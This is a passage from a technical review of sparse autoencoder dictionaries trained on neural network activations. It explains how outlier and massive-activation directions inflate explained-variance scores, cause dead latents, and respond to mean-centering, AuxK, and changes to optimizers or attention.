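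The theorem concerns one text and does not subtract the mean, whereas researchers train dictionaries on centered activations from thousands of texts. The spikes from all these texts add up along one line only if they point the same way. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports this alignment in the first token's vector, which has almost the same direction for every input after the layer where massive activations appear.

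Centering then changes little. Suppose that a fraction p of tokens carry a spike of length M along a fixed direction, while the rest average zero and have a typical length r perpendicular to it. The variance along the spike direction is p(1 − p)M², and the variance in all other directions together is (1 − p)r². PC1's share of the variance, w₁, is therefore

w₁ = pM² / (pM² + r²)

With p = 1/128 and M = 100r, w₁ is again 98.7%.

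### Many ways to rebuild one direction

Suppose for the moment that the dictionary has nothing to reproduce except PC1, so that x = a v, where v is the unit vector along PC1 and a is a positive number. One latent with decoder direction v and activation a does this perfectly. Delisle and Tan show that two latents can do it just as well. Choose any unit vector u perpendicular to v and any angle θ between 0° and 90°, and set

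d₊ = cos θ v + sin θ u

d₋ = cos θ v − sin θ u

Both decoder directions have unit length and lie at angle θ to PC1. If each latent has activation a/(2 cos θ), the components along u cancel and those along v sum to a v, so the reconstruction error is zero. The encoder can produce these activations for every positive a because each is a fixed multiple of v·x. If a can also be negative, two more latents with the opposite directions cover the negative values.

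TopK doesn't penalize how strongly latents fire, so when k is at least 2 there are infinitely many perfect solutions, one for each choice of u and θ. If a second dictionary has the same θ but uses a direction u′ perpendicular to both u and v, the cosine between any of its decoder vectors and any in the first dictionary has magnitude cos²θ, which is 0.25 at θ = 60°. Delisle and Tan count a latent as shared between two dictionaries if its best match has a cosine of at least 0.7, so these two would share no latents even though they reproduce the same signal.

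An L1 penalty breaks the tie. Take a = 100 and θ = 60°. Since cos 60° is 0.5, each of the two latents needs an activation of 100, and the activations sum to 200. A single aligned latent needs only 100, so its penalty is half as large. The same holds for any number of latents. If x = Σ zⱼdⱼ with nonnegative activations and unit decoder directions, then taking the dot product of both sides with the unit vector e = x/‖x‖ gives

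‖x‖ = Σ zⱼ (e·dⱼ) ≤ Σ zⱼ

because no e·dⱼ can exceed 1. The two sides are equal only if every active decoder direction points exactly along x. An exact reconstruction of PC1 is therefore cheapest when all the latents that take part are aligned with it. The argument requires decoder directions of fixed length. Without that constraint, a dictionary could lower the penalty simply by lengthening its decoder vectors and shrinking its activations.

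The pair also behaves strangely when a researcher removes one of its members. A common way to measure a latent's importance is to set it to zero and see how much worse the language model predicts text. With a = 100 and θ = 60°, removing d₋ leaves

100 d₊ = 50 v + 86.6 u

The reconstruction is now 50 units too small along PC1, which adds 2,500 to the squared error. It also has 86.6 units along u, a direction perpendicular to PC1 in which the activation has no component, and this adds another 7,500.

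| Latents removed | Error along PC1 | Error perpendicular to PC1 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One | 2,500 | 7,500 | 10,000 |
| Both | 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 |

By this measure, removing one latent does as much damage as removing both, and three quarters of the damage from removing one is perpendicular to PC1. In general, the perpendicular error is a² tan²θ/4, which has no upper limit. At θ = 80° it is about 80,000, eight times the squared length of the signal. A latent can therefore score as highly important merely because another latent was cancelling most of what it added. The direction u is arbitrary, and a dictionary trained from another seed would probably have a different one.

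The construction proves that such solutions exist, but not that training finds them. In a real dictionary the tie is not quite exact, since a second latent used for PC1 takes one of the k places that another latent could have filled on that token. But real activations are never a v alone, and a partly aligned latent may also be useful for its other component. The tiles that Delisle and Tan found in trained dictionaries fit the construction, and adding a penalty on activation size to TopK made the most important latents far more reproducible.

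### Why the score looks too good

The error x − x̂ has a part along PC1 and a part perpendicular to it, and by Pythagoras their squared lengths add up to the squared length of the whole. Averaging over tokens and dividing by the total variance gives

FVU = w₁ FVU₁ + (1 − w₁) FVU_content

FVU₁ is the fraction of PC1's own variance that the reconstruction misses. FVU_content, which Delisle and Tan call content FVU, is the same fraction for the variance in all other directions. The usual score is thus an average of the two, and w₁ determines the weights. If the dictionary reproduces PC1 almost perfectly, the first term drops out, and

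FVU_content ≈ FVU / (1 − w₁)

In Qwen-2.5-7B, w₁ is 99.888%, so the factor 1/(1 − w₁) is about 893. Delisle and Tan's dictionaries for this model have an FVU of 0.00037, so a paper could report that they explain 99.96% of the variance. Multiplying the FVU by 893 gives a content FVU of about 0.33, which means the reconstruction misses about a third of the variance outside PC1.

The table gives their figures for five models, measured on text that the dictionaries had not seen in training.

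| Model | w₁ | FVU | 1/(1 − w₁) | Content FVU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.888% | 0.00037 | 893 | 0.330 |
| GPT-2 | 96.850% | 0.0044 | 31.7 | 0.141 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.206% | 0.0086 | 26.4 | 0.227 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 77.575% | 0.0467 | 4.5 | 0.208 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.286% | 0.0667 | 3.3 | 0.217 |

The approximation assumes that the error along PC1 is small, and in these dictionaries it is less than 0.3% of the total error. The measured ratio of content FVU to FVU is within 0.2% of 1/(1 − w₁).

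The Qwen dictionaries have the best standard FVU in the table, and those for Gemma-2-9B have the worst, 180 times higher. But the Qwen dictionaries have the worst content FVU, with Gemma-2-9B in the middle. Standard FVU is therefore nearly useless for comparing dictionaries across models, or across layers of one model, unless w₁ is similar. It can still correctly rank two dictionaries for the same activations if both reproduce PC1 equally well, but the differences will look tiny.

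Training minimizes the same sum, so the imbalance affects what a dictionary learns as well as how it scores. For Qwen-2.5-7B, missing an extra 0.1% of the variance along PC1 would raise the overall FVU by 0.001, while reducing the content FVU from 0.33 to zero would lower the overall FVU by only 0.00037. As long as the reconstruction along PC1 is slightly wrong, a small correction there lowers the loss more than any improvement elsewhere.

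Content FVU is still weighted by variance, so it fixes the problem only if the dominant variance lies along a single direction. Simon and colleagues report that in Evo1, a model of DNA sequences, 4 of the 4,096 principal components hold 99% of the variance, so the other three could still dominate the score after PC1 is left out. Content FVU also excludes errors along PC1. Because attention sinks depend on massive activations in many models, a dictionary that got PC1 wrong could seriously damage the model's predictions and still have an excellent content FVU. It therefore makes sense to report ordinary FVU as well.

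### Why γ and w₁ can disagree

Outlier severity γ and PC1's share w₁ both rise with the size of some outlier, and it would be easy to take them for two measures of one problem. The spike model shows that they are not. If a fraction p of tokens carry a spike of length M and everything else is negligible, M cancels from the ratio of the mean, pM, to the standard deviation, M√(p(1 − p)):

γ = √(p / (1 − p))

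When spikes occur on 1% of tokens, γ is 0.1 whether the spike is a hundred or a million times as long as an ordinary vector, while w₁ climbs towards 100% over that range. Spikes would have to occur on half of all tokens for γ to reach 1. A constant offset can raise γ without limit but doesn't change w₁, because PC1 is computed from the centered activations.

GPT-2 is close to the pure spike, with γ below 1 and w₁ of about 97%. Only 1.4% of the tokens in Delisle and Tan's sample had unusually long vectors. For spikes that rare, the formula above gives a γ of about 0.12, though ordinary tokens have a mean of their own, which can raise the true value.

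γ is measured after per-token LayerNorm and w₁ is not, but this difference doesn't explain the disagreement. Without LayerNorm, γ in GPT-2 is even lower, typically by a factor of 2.5, because long vectors add more to the standard deviation than to the mean. Simon and colleagues normalize because the length of a token's vector doesn't affect which latents it activates at the start of training. Multiplying the vector by a positive number multiplies all its initial pre-activations by that number, which leaves their order unchanged.

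The same reasoning explains how a model can have an extreme PC1 and few dead latents. A spike changes the ranking of latents only on the tokens that carry it. On the other 98.6% of GPT-2's tokens, the latents rank according to ordinary content, and most of them reach the top k at some point. At γ = 1, the ReLU formula predicts one dead latent in 100,000. So a GPT-2 dictionary can start with practically all its latents alive and still have a final score that understates its content error by a factor of about 32.

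A direction that dominates on most tokens does more harm than one that spikes rarely. The variance of a latent's pre-activation is wᵀΣw, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. If a few directions hold nearly all the variance on ordinary tokens too, latents that point elsewhere have small pre-activations everywhere and may never reach the top k. Centering does not help them, since they would be dead even with a mean of zero. A rare spike can also produce a high w₁ in raw activations, so Simon and colleagues distinguish the two cases by the effective rank of the normalized activations, which measures how many directions share the variance.

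The mean and PC1 can point in nearly the same direction. In Pythia-1.4B, Delisle and Tan found a cosine of 0.949 between them, as the spike model predicts if the spikes contribute most of the mean. Subtracting the mean doesn't remove PC1. Delisle and Tan subtracted it before training all their dictionaries, and the dominant direction remained. In the spike model, the subtraction also gives each ordinary token a new offset of length pM. With p = 1/128 and M = 100r, that offset is 0.78r, nearly as long as the token's own vector, and it grows in proportion to M.

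## Experiments on language models: what creates the outliers and what happens when they are removed

Training experiments suggest that outliers fall on single coordinates because of the Adam optimizer and normalization layers that give each coordinate its own gain. Neither explains why the values are so large. The best evidence suggests that attention sinks are the reason. Researchers can now train language models without coordinate outliers with almost no loss in quality, but it is less clear that dictionaries for such models would be better. Most of these experiments measure how unevenly activations are distributed over the coordinates, whereas the harm to a dictionary depends on γ and w₁, which don't change under rotation.

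### Ruling out normalization and rounding

Elhage and colleagues studied a 200-million-parameter model with 1,280 coordinates in its residual stream. They called any value above 6 in magnitude an outlier and counted the coordinates that had at least one outlier in a batch of 128 sequences of 1,024 tokens. A typical layer had 20 to 60 such coordinates.

The main measure was kurtosis, computed over the 1,280 entries of each token's vector and averaged over tokens, because any threshold for outliers is somewhat arbitrary. Kurtosis was far above 3, the value expected for random directions, so the experiments tested which part of the model or its training made the coordinates differ from random directions.

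The first experiment tested whether LayerNorm creates the outliers. A model whose LayerNorm had no mean subtraction, and one shared gain instead of one per coordinate, trained as well as the standard model, and its activations had, if anything, heavier tails. Outliers can therefore arise without either feature.

The other possible cause was rounding. Adding a large and a small value in the same coordinate loses floating-point precision, so a model might learn to keep features of different sizes in different coordinates. Rotating a trained model barely changed its loss, but rounding could still have influenced the gradients during training, so Elhage and colleagues trained two more models with fixed random rotations between the stream and the blocks. One used the same rotation everywhere, and the other used a different rotation for each read and write. Both predicted text as well as the original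 model.

| Model | Kurtosis in the stream | Kurtosis where the blocks read |
|---|---|---|
| No rotation | Far above 3 | Far above 3 |
| One shared rotation | About 3 | Far above 3 |
| A different rotation for each read and write | About 3 | Slightly above 3, mainly in early layers |

When the blocks shared one rotation, the outliers lay on the axes in which the blocks store their weights, not on the axes in which the stream adds numbers. This is strong evidence against rounding in the stream as the cause of the outliers. When the blocks had separate rotations, the outliers nearly disappeared, so they seem to need many layers using the same axes.

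Adam scales the update to each stored weight separately. Elhage and colleagues knew of no other coordinate-dependent step of comparable strength, so they concluded by elimination that Adam causes the outliers. They did not train a model with a different optimizer, and they allowed that some unidentified mechanism might contribute. Their reasoning also assumes a single cause. Their LayerNorm experiment shows that outliers can arise without per-coordinate gains, but such gains might still produce outliers in a model trained without Adam.

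The shared-rotation model also shows why kurtosis is a poor guide to dictionary problems. Its stream has a kurtosis of about 3, but γ and w₁ would be the same for a dictionary trained there as for one trained on the rotated copies that the blocks read.

Averaging kurtosis over tokens also hides first-token spikes. The kurtosis of a vector with 1,280 entries cannot be much above 1,280. If the first of 1,024 tokens reached that limit and the rest had a kurtosis of 3, the average would be only about 4.25. The high values that Elhage and colleagues measured must therefore come mostly from outliers on many tokens.

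### Training with other optimizers

Caples and Neuhaus trained a 12-million-parameter transformer on TinyStories, a collection of synthetic children's stories, once with Adam and once with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum. Excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100 with Adam and stayed near 0 with SGD. SGD needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss, which was practical only because the model was so small.

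This is good evidence that Adam causes the alignment in their model, but a 12-million-parameter model trained on children's stories may not behave like a model a thousand times larger. Unlike Adam, SGD treats all directions alike and does not adapt its step sizes, and we can't tell from the comparison which of these differences matters.

Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *From Attention to Activation*, separated the two with an optimizer called OrthoAdam. It multiplies each gradient by a fixed random orthogonal matrix, computes Adam's step in the rotated axes, and rotates the step back. Step sizes still adapt, but along axes unrelated to the model's coordinates. The table shows their results for GPT-2-style models with 130 million parameters. These models all use a modified attention function, described below, that removes the need for attention sinks.

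| Optimizer | Normalization gains | Kurtosis | Largest activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | One shared | 140.0 | 432 | 26.6 |
| RMSProp | One shared | 70.5 | 302 | 27.4 |
| SGD with momentum | One shared | 5.0 | 18 | 25.3 |
| SGD without momentum | One shared | 3.2 | 13 | 33.4 |
| OrthoAdam | One shared | 3.0 | 44 | 26.8 |
| OrthoAdam | One per coordinate (RMSNorm) | 380.9 | 737 | 26.7 |
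| OrthoAdam | One per coordinate (LayerNorm) | 188.4 | 515 | 26.6 |

The SGD models trained for eight times as long as the others. With a shared gain, OrthoAdam reached a kurtosis of 3.0 at nearly the same perplexity as Adam, so the axes along which Adam adapts matter more for kurtosis than the adaptation itself.

The last two rows show that Adam is not the only cause. When Kaul and colleagues gave each coordinate its own gain, the outliers returned, even with OrthoAdam in place of ordinary Adam. Elhage and colleagues found outliers with Adam and no separate gains. Either Adam or separate gains seems to be enough to produce outliers, and a standard language model has both.

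### Whether models need the spikes

A preference for coordinates does not explain why some values reach the thousands. One proposal is that the residual stream serves two conflicting purposes. Blocks should be free to overwrite it as a workspace, but it also holds the result from which the model predicts the next token. On this view, massive activations are a makeshift way to keep some information stable, and a model that stores its result separately should not need them.

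Vemula tested this in June 2026 by splitting the stream in two. Blocks can write to the scratch stream D and erase from it. They can only add to the output stream C, which changes at each step by

C_new = C_old + c · P(D)

where c is a gate between 0 and 1 and P is a learned map. By the end of training, the model makes its predictions from C alone. Vemula trained models with 160 and 290 million parameters and compared them with standard transformers of similar validation loss. The table gives the results at 290 million. The first measure takes each coordinate's average magnitude and divides the largest by the median. The second divides the main outlier's magnitude on the first token by its magnitude over all tokens.

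| Model and stream | Largest coordinate / median | First token / all tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | 28.3 | 1.01 |
| Standard, with normalized attention queries and keys | 6.8 | 0.13 |
| Two streams: scratch | 17.8 | 2.63 |
| Two streams: output | 7.0 | 3.36 |
| Two streams, stronger sparsity penalty: output | 6.3 | 4.69 |

The output stream's outlier is smaller than the standard transformer's but much more concentrated on the first token. The smaller model gave a similar result, with a first-token ratio of 3.04. Penalizing writes to the output stream six times as strongly increased the concentration further. Vemula concludes that the model rebuilds the outlier in whichever stream it uses for predictions, and therefore that the outlier probably has a function.

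A simpler explanation may be that the output stream's main outlier was copied from the scratch stream. The equation for C allows this because P starts out close to the identity map, so at first the output stream receives copies of the scratch stream. The main outlier is also in coordinate 22 in both streams. Furthermore, an outlier in the output stream can't do much for attention, because the blocks read mainly from the scratch stream.

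The scratch stream is more informative because it still has a large outlier even though it no longer has to hold the final result. This counts against the idea that the two conflicting jobs create the outlier, but the experiment does not identify another function for it. Normalizing the queries and keys removed the concentration of attention on the first token without clearly raising perplexity, so these small models can work without that concentration. Vemula trained only one seed per configuration.

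Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found better evidence that the first token's spike has a function. When they deleted it in LLaMA3 8B, the attention sinks also disappeared.

### How the optimizer and the sink could both be responsible

Rotating a whole transformer leaves its predictions unchanged, so a spike is no more useful on a coordinate axis than in any other direction. The need for a sink might therefore explain why a spike is long, but not why it lies on a few coordinates. Adam and per-coordinate gains might explain only the direction. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) attributes the spikes' growth to weight decay, which also has no preferred axes because it shrinks all weights in the same proportion.

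If this account is right, the first-token spike should shrink when attention heads no longer need a sink. If the optimizer adapts along random axes instead of the model's coordinate axes, the spike should keep its large norm but spread over many coordinates, and kurtosis should fall.

Kaul and colleagues tested both changes. To remove the need for a sink, they replaced the softmax in attention with

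softmax-1(xᵢ) = exp(xᵢ) / (1 + Σⱼ exp(xⱼ))

The extra 1 in the denominator lets a head's weights add up to less than one, so a head with nothing relevant to attend to can give every token almost no weight. The table shows GPT-2-style models with 130 million parameters and a shared normalization gain, trained for longer than those in the previous comparison. The last column gives the share of all head and query-token pairs in which the first token receives the most attention.

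| Optimizer | Attention | Kurtosis, first token | Kurtosis, later tokens | First token receives most attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | Softmax | 514.9 | 141.5 | 53% |
| Adam | Softmax-1 | 175.4 | 144.2 | 2% |
| OrthoAdam | Softmax | 446.4 | 20.2 | 42% |
| OrthoAdam | Softmax-1 | 10.1 | 7.3 | 2% |

The first prediction holds. With Adam, softmax-1 lowered the largest first-token activation, averaged over layers, from 7,018 to 1,134, while the largest activation on later tokens hardly changed (from 1,015 to 968). The sink therefore seems to account for most of the spike's size, but not for the outliers on other tokens.

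The second prediction fails. OrthoAdam greatly reduced kurtosis on later tokens but left it at 446 on the first token. In a Llama-style model of the same size, OrthoAdam alone changed neither. So the optimizer's axes explain much of the alignment on later tokens in the GPT-2-style model, but an unknown factor can keep a first-token spike on the coordinates as long as attention heads need a sink. Combining both changes also worked in a larger model with 1.4 billion parameters, lowering first-token kurtosis from 1,657 to 3.1 without worsening perplexity.

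### Pretraining without outliers

The trouble that outliers cause in low-bit storage has motivated several attempts to prevent them in larger models. The most thorough test of the optimizer's role is by Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*. They trained Llama-style models with 1.4 billion parameters and made three changes to the standard recipe:

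- They replaced Adam with Muon for all weights except the embeddings.
- They gave each normalization layer a single shared gain.
- They added a learned matrix after the embeddings, and another before the output, to spread any outliers over many coordinates.

Muon computes its update from a whole gradient matrix G at once. If G has the singular value decomposition UΣVᵀ, the update is approximately UVᵀ, which makes the step about equally large in every singular direction. Rotating the gradient to QG rotates the update in the same way, to QUVᵀ. Muon therefore has no preferred coordinates, unlike Adam.

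After 100 billion tokens, replacing Adam with Muon had lowered excess kurtosis only from 1,819 to 1,575. Training the embeddings with Muon too lowered it to 361. Adding just one of the other two changes left it at 67 or 703, depending on the change. Only the full recipe brought it down to 0.04, with a perplexity of 11.2 compared with 11.4 for Adam. These results fit the finding that per-coordinate gains can produce outliers without Adam. They also suggest that Adam can introduce outliers through the embeddings alone.

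Park and colleagues then trained a model with the full recipe on a trillion tokens. Its kurtosis stayed low throughout, and training took only 2% longer than with Adam. Coordinate outliers are therefore avoidable at this scale, though the recipe has not yet been shown to work on much larger models.

The model had no massive activations but still had attention sinks, although the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) credits changes to the training recipe with eliminating both. Softmax depends on the differences between scores, so a head can favour one token without extreme scores. The new model's heads produce the necessary differences with moderate values in many coordinates, whereas in the Adam model a few very large entries in the queries and keys give most tokens strongly negative scores.

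*A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026) proposes that a model can also use an outlier to control the scale of the other entries, because one huge entry makes all the others smaller after RMSNorm. If so, giving the model a more direct way to control that scale should make the outlier unnecessary. The paper tests two such ways in a mixture-of-experts model with 24 billion parameters, of which about 3 billion are active on each token.

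GatedNorm, which adds a learned gate, kept activations small throughout training. With PreAffine, which adds a learned scale, outliers surged in the first 10% of training but soon faded as a few entries of the scale grew large. The large values had apparently moved from the activations into the weights.

Low kurtosis does not guarantee that a model will be easier for a dictionary to fit. Kurtosis computed within each token's vector misses a spike that is spread over all the coordinates, although a measure pooled over many tokens would detect a large spike. The learned matrices that Park and colleagues add are meant to spread outliers in this way. They have released their checkpoints, so researchers could measure γ and w₁ directly and train matching dictionaries on their model and on a similar one trained with Adam.

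### Removing the spikes from a vision model

Delisle and Tan compared dictionaries with and without the spikes in DINOv2, a transformer that processes images as a grid of patches. In the standard model, some patches have vectors up to 57 times as long as the median, and PC1 accounts for 96.2% of the variance. Earlier researchers found that such models store intermediate results in uninformative background patches. They gave the model register tokens, which correspond to no part of the image, so it could store those results there instead.

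Delisle and Tan tested a version of DINOv2 trained with four registers. They also added a register to the standard model without retraining it, by finding the hidden MLP units most active on the long patches and moving those units' largest activations to the new token. The second method is closer to a controlled experiment because it leaves the weights unchanged. Each dictionary had 6,144 latents, with about 32 active per patch, and the results are averages over three seeds.

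| Model | w₁ | FVU | Content FVU | Sharing rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 96.2% | 0.013 | 0.343 | 28.8% |
| Register added, 2 units moved | 75.7% | 0.085 | 0.349 | 25.3% |
| Register added, 50 units moved | 4.0% | 0.415 | 0.429 | 13.8% |
| Trained with registers | 4.0% | 0.428 | 0.441 | 15.9% |

Registers nearly close the gap between FVU and content FVU, as the formula 1/(1 − w₁) predicts. The effect is clearest in the row with two moved units, where FVU is more than six times as high as in the standard model but content FVU is almost the same. Judged by FVU alone, the dictionary would seem to have become much worse.

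But the gap closes because content FVU rises, from 0.343 to 0.429 with 50 units moved. The two values are not strictly comparable, because moving the activations also changes the variance outside PC1, and the long patches may have had variance there that was easy to reconstruct. Even so, these results give no evidence that dictionaries capture the content better once the spikes are gone.

The sharing rate, the proportion of latents shared between seeds, falls by about half. This is surprising if spikes make latents unstable, although the median latent's best match gets slightly closer, with cosine similarity rising from 0.40 to 0.47. Delisle and Tan also trained dictionaries on the standard model after subtracting PC1 from its activations. Content FVU improved slightly, to 0.333, but the sharing rate again fell, to 16.6%. Losing PC1 therefore seems to lower the sharing rate in this model,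 with or without registers.

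## Experiments on autoencoders: constant offsets, dead latents and mean-centering

Simon and colleagues tested the formulas for dead latents on artificial activations and on 19 trained models. Outlier severity γ predicted how many latents started dead, and at high γ most of them stayed dead no matter how long training lasted. Starting the dictionary's bias at the center of the activations prevented these deaths in almost every model. The severe cases were all biological and vision models. The researchers could train a dictionary without dead latents on every language model they tried.

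### Predicted and observed death rates

Simon and colleagues used artificial data to control γ directly. They built 50-dimensional vectors, each combining five of 100 random directions, and added the same constant to one coordinate of every vector. Raising the constant increased γ from about 1 to 50. The share of latents that never fired at the start of training rose with every increase in γ, as predicted.

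A further test kept the mean fixed and varied the spread around it. The death rates followed the same curves, so they depend on the ratio between the mean and the spread, not on the size of the mean alone. The pattern also held for dictionaries 10 to 100 times as wide as the input, with k from 5 to 100. Because γ was the only property of the data that changed within each comparison, these tests are good evidence that the offset itself causes latents to die.

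Simon and colleagues measured γ and the initial death rate on real activations from 454 layers of language, vision, protein and genomic models. Spearman's rank correlation between the two, which is 1 if both put the layers in the same order, was 0.89 for deaths by TopK (latents that never rank in the top k) and 0.82 for deaths by ReLU (latents whose pre-activations are always negative). The formulas have no adjustable parameters that could have been tuned to the data. But neighbouring layers of a model have similar activations, so the 454 layers amount to far fewer independent tests.

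The result also depends on measuring γ after per-token LayerNorm. Without this normalization, the correlation within DINOv3-7B, a vision model, was −0.61, because the layers with the worst offsets also had the most uneven token lengths. The normalization is justified because token length has no effect on initial deaths.

### Which models are affected

Simon and colleagues then trained TopK dictionaries with 8,192 latents on a middle layer of each of 14 models, at several learning rates. The share of dead latents ranged from under 5% to over 95%. For many protein and vision models, most latents were dead even at the best settings. The share could vary as much between layers of one model as between models. In ESM3, over 80% of latents were dead in early layers and under 20% in later ones.

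The language models were GPT-2, two sizes of Pythia and two sizes of ModernBERT, a recent successor to BERT. They contributed 87 of the 454 layers, and none has more than about 410 million parameters. The good result for language models is therefore weak evidence about models a hundred times larger. Even in these models, 33% of latents were dead before training in one layer of GPT-2, and 68% in one layer of ModernBERT.

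Dictionaries for large language models can also lose latents for other reasons. Gao and colleagues, who worked with GPT-2 and GPT-4, had up to 90% dead latents without countermeasures. They initialized the bias at a central point of the activations, which should have removed any constant offset, and they describe latents that stop firing during training. When they initialized each encoder direction parallel to its decoder direction and added the AuxK loss described below, only 7% of latents were dead in a dictionary of 16 million.

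An earlier explanation for dead latents was the L1 penalty. Templeton, Batson and Henighan (2024), in *Circuits Updates*, studied latents that almost never fired in dictionaries for MLP neurons, and concluded that the penalty had suppressed them before they learned a useful direction. Simon and colleagues produced the same effect in Stable Diffusion 3.5, an image generator. Their ReLU dictionary started with no dead latents, but a strong L1 penalty killed about 80% of its latents during training. Removing the offset doesn't prevent this.

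### A constant offset in a birdsong model

OSU NLP Group's *Debugging Bird-MAE Activations* is an informal account of a single case. Bird-MAE, a transformer for bird sounds, has 24 layers and 1,024 coordinates. About 80% of the latents in the group's TopK dictionaries were dead from the start of training.

To find out why, the group compared 300,000 activation vectors from layer 14 with the same number from a DINOv3 model without the problem. A separate cluster of very large values came entirely from coordinate 296, which ranged from about 2,550 to 4,625, while most other coordinates stayed between −10 and 10. Since coordinate 296 never came near zero, it had a constant offset rather than a massive activation. If all the other coordinates stay within ±10, γ after per-token normalization is at least about 8.

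The group then traced coordinate 296 through the model. Its value was ordinary in the embedding and jumped to about 2,200 in the first block. The first attention layer's output was also ordinary, so the large value came from the first MLP, whose output weights for that coordinate were unusually large. Later blocks receive little of this value because their LayerNorms have learned gains close to zero for that coordinate.

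The group fixed the problem by recording activations after the LayerNorm that precedes each MLP. They report that training then worked normally, but not what fraction of latents died. A dictionary trained this way represents the MLP's normalized input rather than the residual stream itself. Mean-centering should also have removed the offset, but the group does not report testing it.

### How dead latents revive

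Training repairs the damage because the bias can learn the mean, but the repair is slow because a dead latent gets no gradient of its own and can revive only if other parameters change. Simon and colleagues tracked this process on artificial data for two million steps, with 4,096 vectors per step. Their results at γ = 20 were as follows.

1. The latents best aligned with the mean fire on every token and learn to reproduce it. Their decoder directions have unit length, so their activations must grow. The value a latent needs to enter the top k rises with them.
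2. Once these latents have captured the mean, their activations shrink and the bar drops. Other latents with positive pre-activations can now enter the top k. Most deaths by TopK end in this way within about 200,000 steps.
3. The same downward pressure pushes some active latents below zero on every token, which adds new deaths by ReLU. Simon and colleagues call this collateral death.
4. A latent whose pre-activation is always negative has to wait for the bias b. Its shift is w·(μ − b), which approaches zero as b approaches the mean. This takes far longer, and some latents were still dead after two million steps.

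Repeating the training with the bias frozen separated the two kinds of revival. Latents that were dead because of TopK revived almost as before, but those that were dead because of ReLU never revived.

As the outlier becomes more severe, new deaths by ReLU offset more of the fall in deaths by TopK. At γ = 8 almost no latents newly died by ReLU. At γ = 20 the new deaths offset half of the fall, and at γ = 30 nearly all of it (a rise of 31 percentage points against a fall of 32). The total number of dead latents can therefore look constant while many latents change from one kind of death to the other. In a late layer of Stable Diffusion 3.5, for example, deaths by TopK fell by 79 points and deaths by ReLU rose by 76.

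The bias also takes longer to learn the mean at higher γ:

| γ | Share of the mean that the bias has learned | Training steps |
|---|---|---|
| 5 or less | About 99% | 200,000 |
| About 20 | About 90% | 2 million |
| 30 or more | 50–70% | 2 million |

At γ of 30 or more, 75–90% of latents were still dead at the end.

One reason for the delay is that encoder weights multiply the input and the bias does not. If a coordinate has an offset of 1,000, changing an encoder weight by 0.01 changes the latent's pre-activation by 10, but the bias has to change by the full 1,000 to remove the offset. The other reason is that once active latents reproduce the mean, little error remains to push the bias towards it. When Simon and colleagues froze everything except the bias, the bias covered 99% of the distance to the mean in about 120,000 steps at γ = 20. In normal training it had covered 87% after a million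 steps.

Recovery depends on the length of the mean in the model's own units, whereas the fraction of latents that start dead depends only on γ. AlphaFold3 and layer 9 of ESM3 both have a γ of about 15, and about 98% of latents start dead in each. But the mean is about 80,000 units long in AlphaFold3 and 500 in ESM3. After the same amount of training, 98% of latents were still dead in AlphaFold3, compared with 83% in ESM3.

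A rough calculation shows that the bias learns the mean too slowly to revive dead latents in AlphaFold3. Optimizers such as Adam typically move a parameter by no more than about the learning rate per step. At 10⁻³, the highest rate Simon and colleagues tried, one entry of the bias can move by about 100 in 100,000 steps, or 0.125% of 80,000. They found that the bias had learned less than 0.3% of the mean after 100,000 steps in AlphaFold3 and two other high-γ layers. Dividing all activations by one large number should therefore speed up revival, although it leaves γ and the initial deaths unchanged.

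Simon and colleagues argue that the delay is not specific to one optimizer, because it also occurs with SignSGD, which moves every parameter by the same amount at each step. But Adam also moves parameters by similar amounts, so the test doesn't show how the bias would behave under plain gradient descent.

### What AuxK repairs

AuxK is an auxiliary loss that Gao and colleagues designed to give dead latents a gradient. It first computes the error e = x − x̂ that the dictionary leaves on a token. It then takes the dead latents with the largest pre-activations, typically 512 of them, and uses them to build an estimate ê of that error. The full loss is

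‖x − x̂‖² + α‖e − ê‖²

with α usually 1/32. A dead latent can lower this loss by learning to represent something that the active latents miss. The extra term adds only about 10% to the cost of training.

In the version that Simon and colleagues tested, a ReLU comes before this second reconstruction, so a latent with a negative pre-activation still gets no gradient. Yet in their experiments AuxK mainly reduced deaths by ReLU. They traced this effect to collateral death. AuxK gives a gradient to latents that are positive but rank too low to be selected, which keeps them above zero while the threshold for selection drops. AuxK didn't make the bias learn faster at any γ they tried.

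AuxK helps most at moderate γ. It prevented nearly all collateral death up to γ = 20 but almost none at γ = 30, where most latents dead by ReLU had been dead from the start. In layer 24 of ESM3, where γ is about 8, it reduced the share of dead latents at the end of training from about 75% to 25%. In the worst model tested, it left at least 75% of latents dead.

AuxK sometimes helps at high γ. In one experiment on artificial data with γ = 40, it brought the number of dead latents close to that of a centered dictionary, but this took about 800,000 steps. In a separate set of runs at the same γ, with a larger dictionary, more than 84% of latents stayed dead at every learning rate except the highest.

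Anthropic's training recipe deals with negative pre-activations more directly. Conerly, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, start the decoder bias at zero but set each latent's encoder bias so that every latent fires on the same small share of a data sample. A latent with a shift of −10 starts with an encoder bias that cancels the shift. They also add a small penalty that gives every inactive latent a gradient, and divide the activations by a constant so that the average vector has length √d. They credit the initial biases and the penalty with reducing dead latents, but they did not test every part separately. The dictionary still has to learn the mean, since the encoder biases don't contribute to the reconstruction.

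### Mean-centering

Simon and colleagues center the activations through the decoder bias, which adds no overhead at run time. Without any auxiliary loss, this reduced the share of latents that start dead from 83% to near zero in ESM3 and from 98% to under 5% in AlphaFold3. In layer 24 of ESM3, the share of dead latents stayed near zero throughout training. Centering helped models with high γ most and made little difference in GPT-2 and Pythia, which fits the proposed mechanism.

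The true directions in the artificial data are known, so it is possible to check directly whether the additional live latents represent anything new. At γ = 40, the latent closest to each true direction had an average cosine similarity to it of 0.97 in a centered dictionary and 0.38 in an uncentered one.

For ESM3, Simon and colleagues used 187 biological concepts from the protein database Swiss-Prot. They counted a concept as captured if a single latent predicted it with an F1 score above 0.7, where F1 combines precision and recall and is 1 at best. Dictionaries with 16 active latents per token gave these counts:

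| Latents | Concepts captured without centering | Concepts captured with centering |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 61 | 100 |
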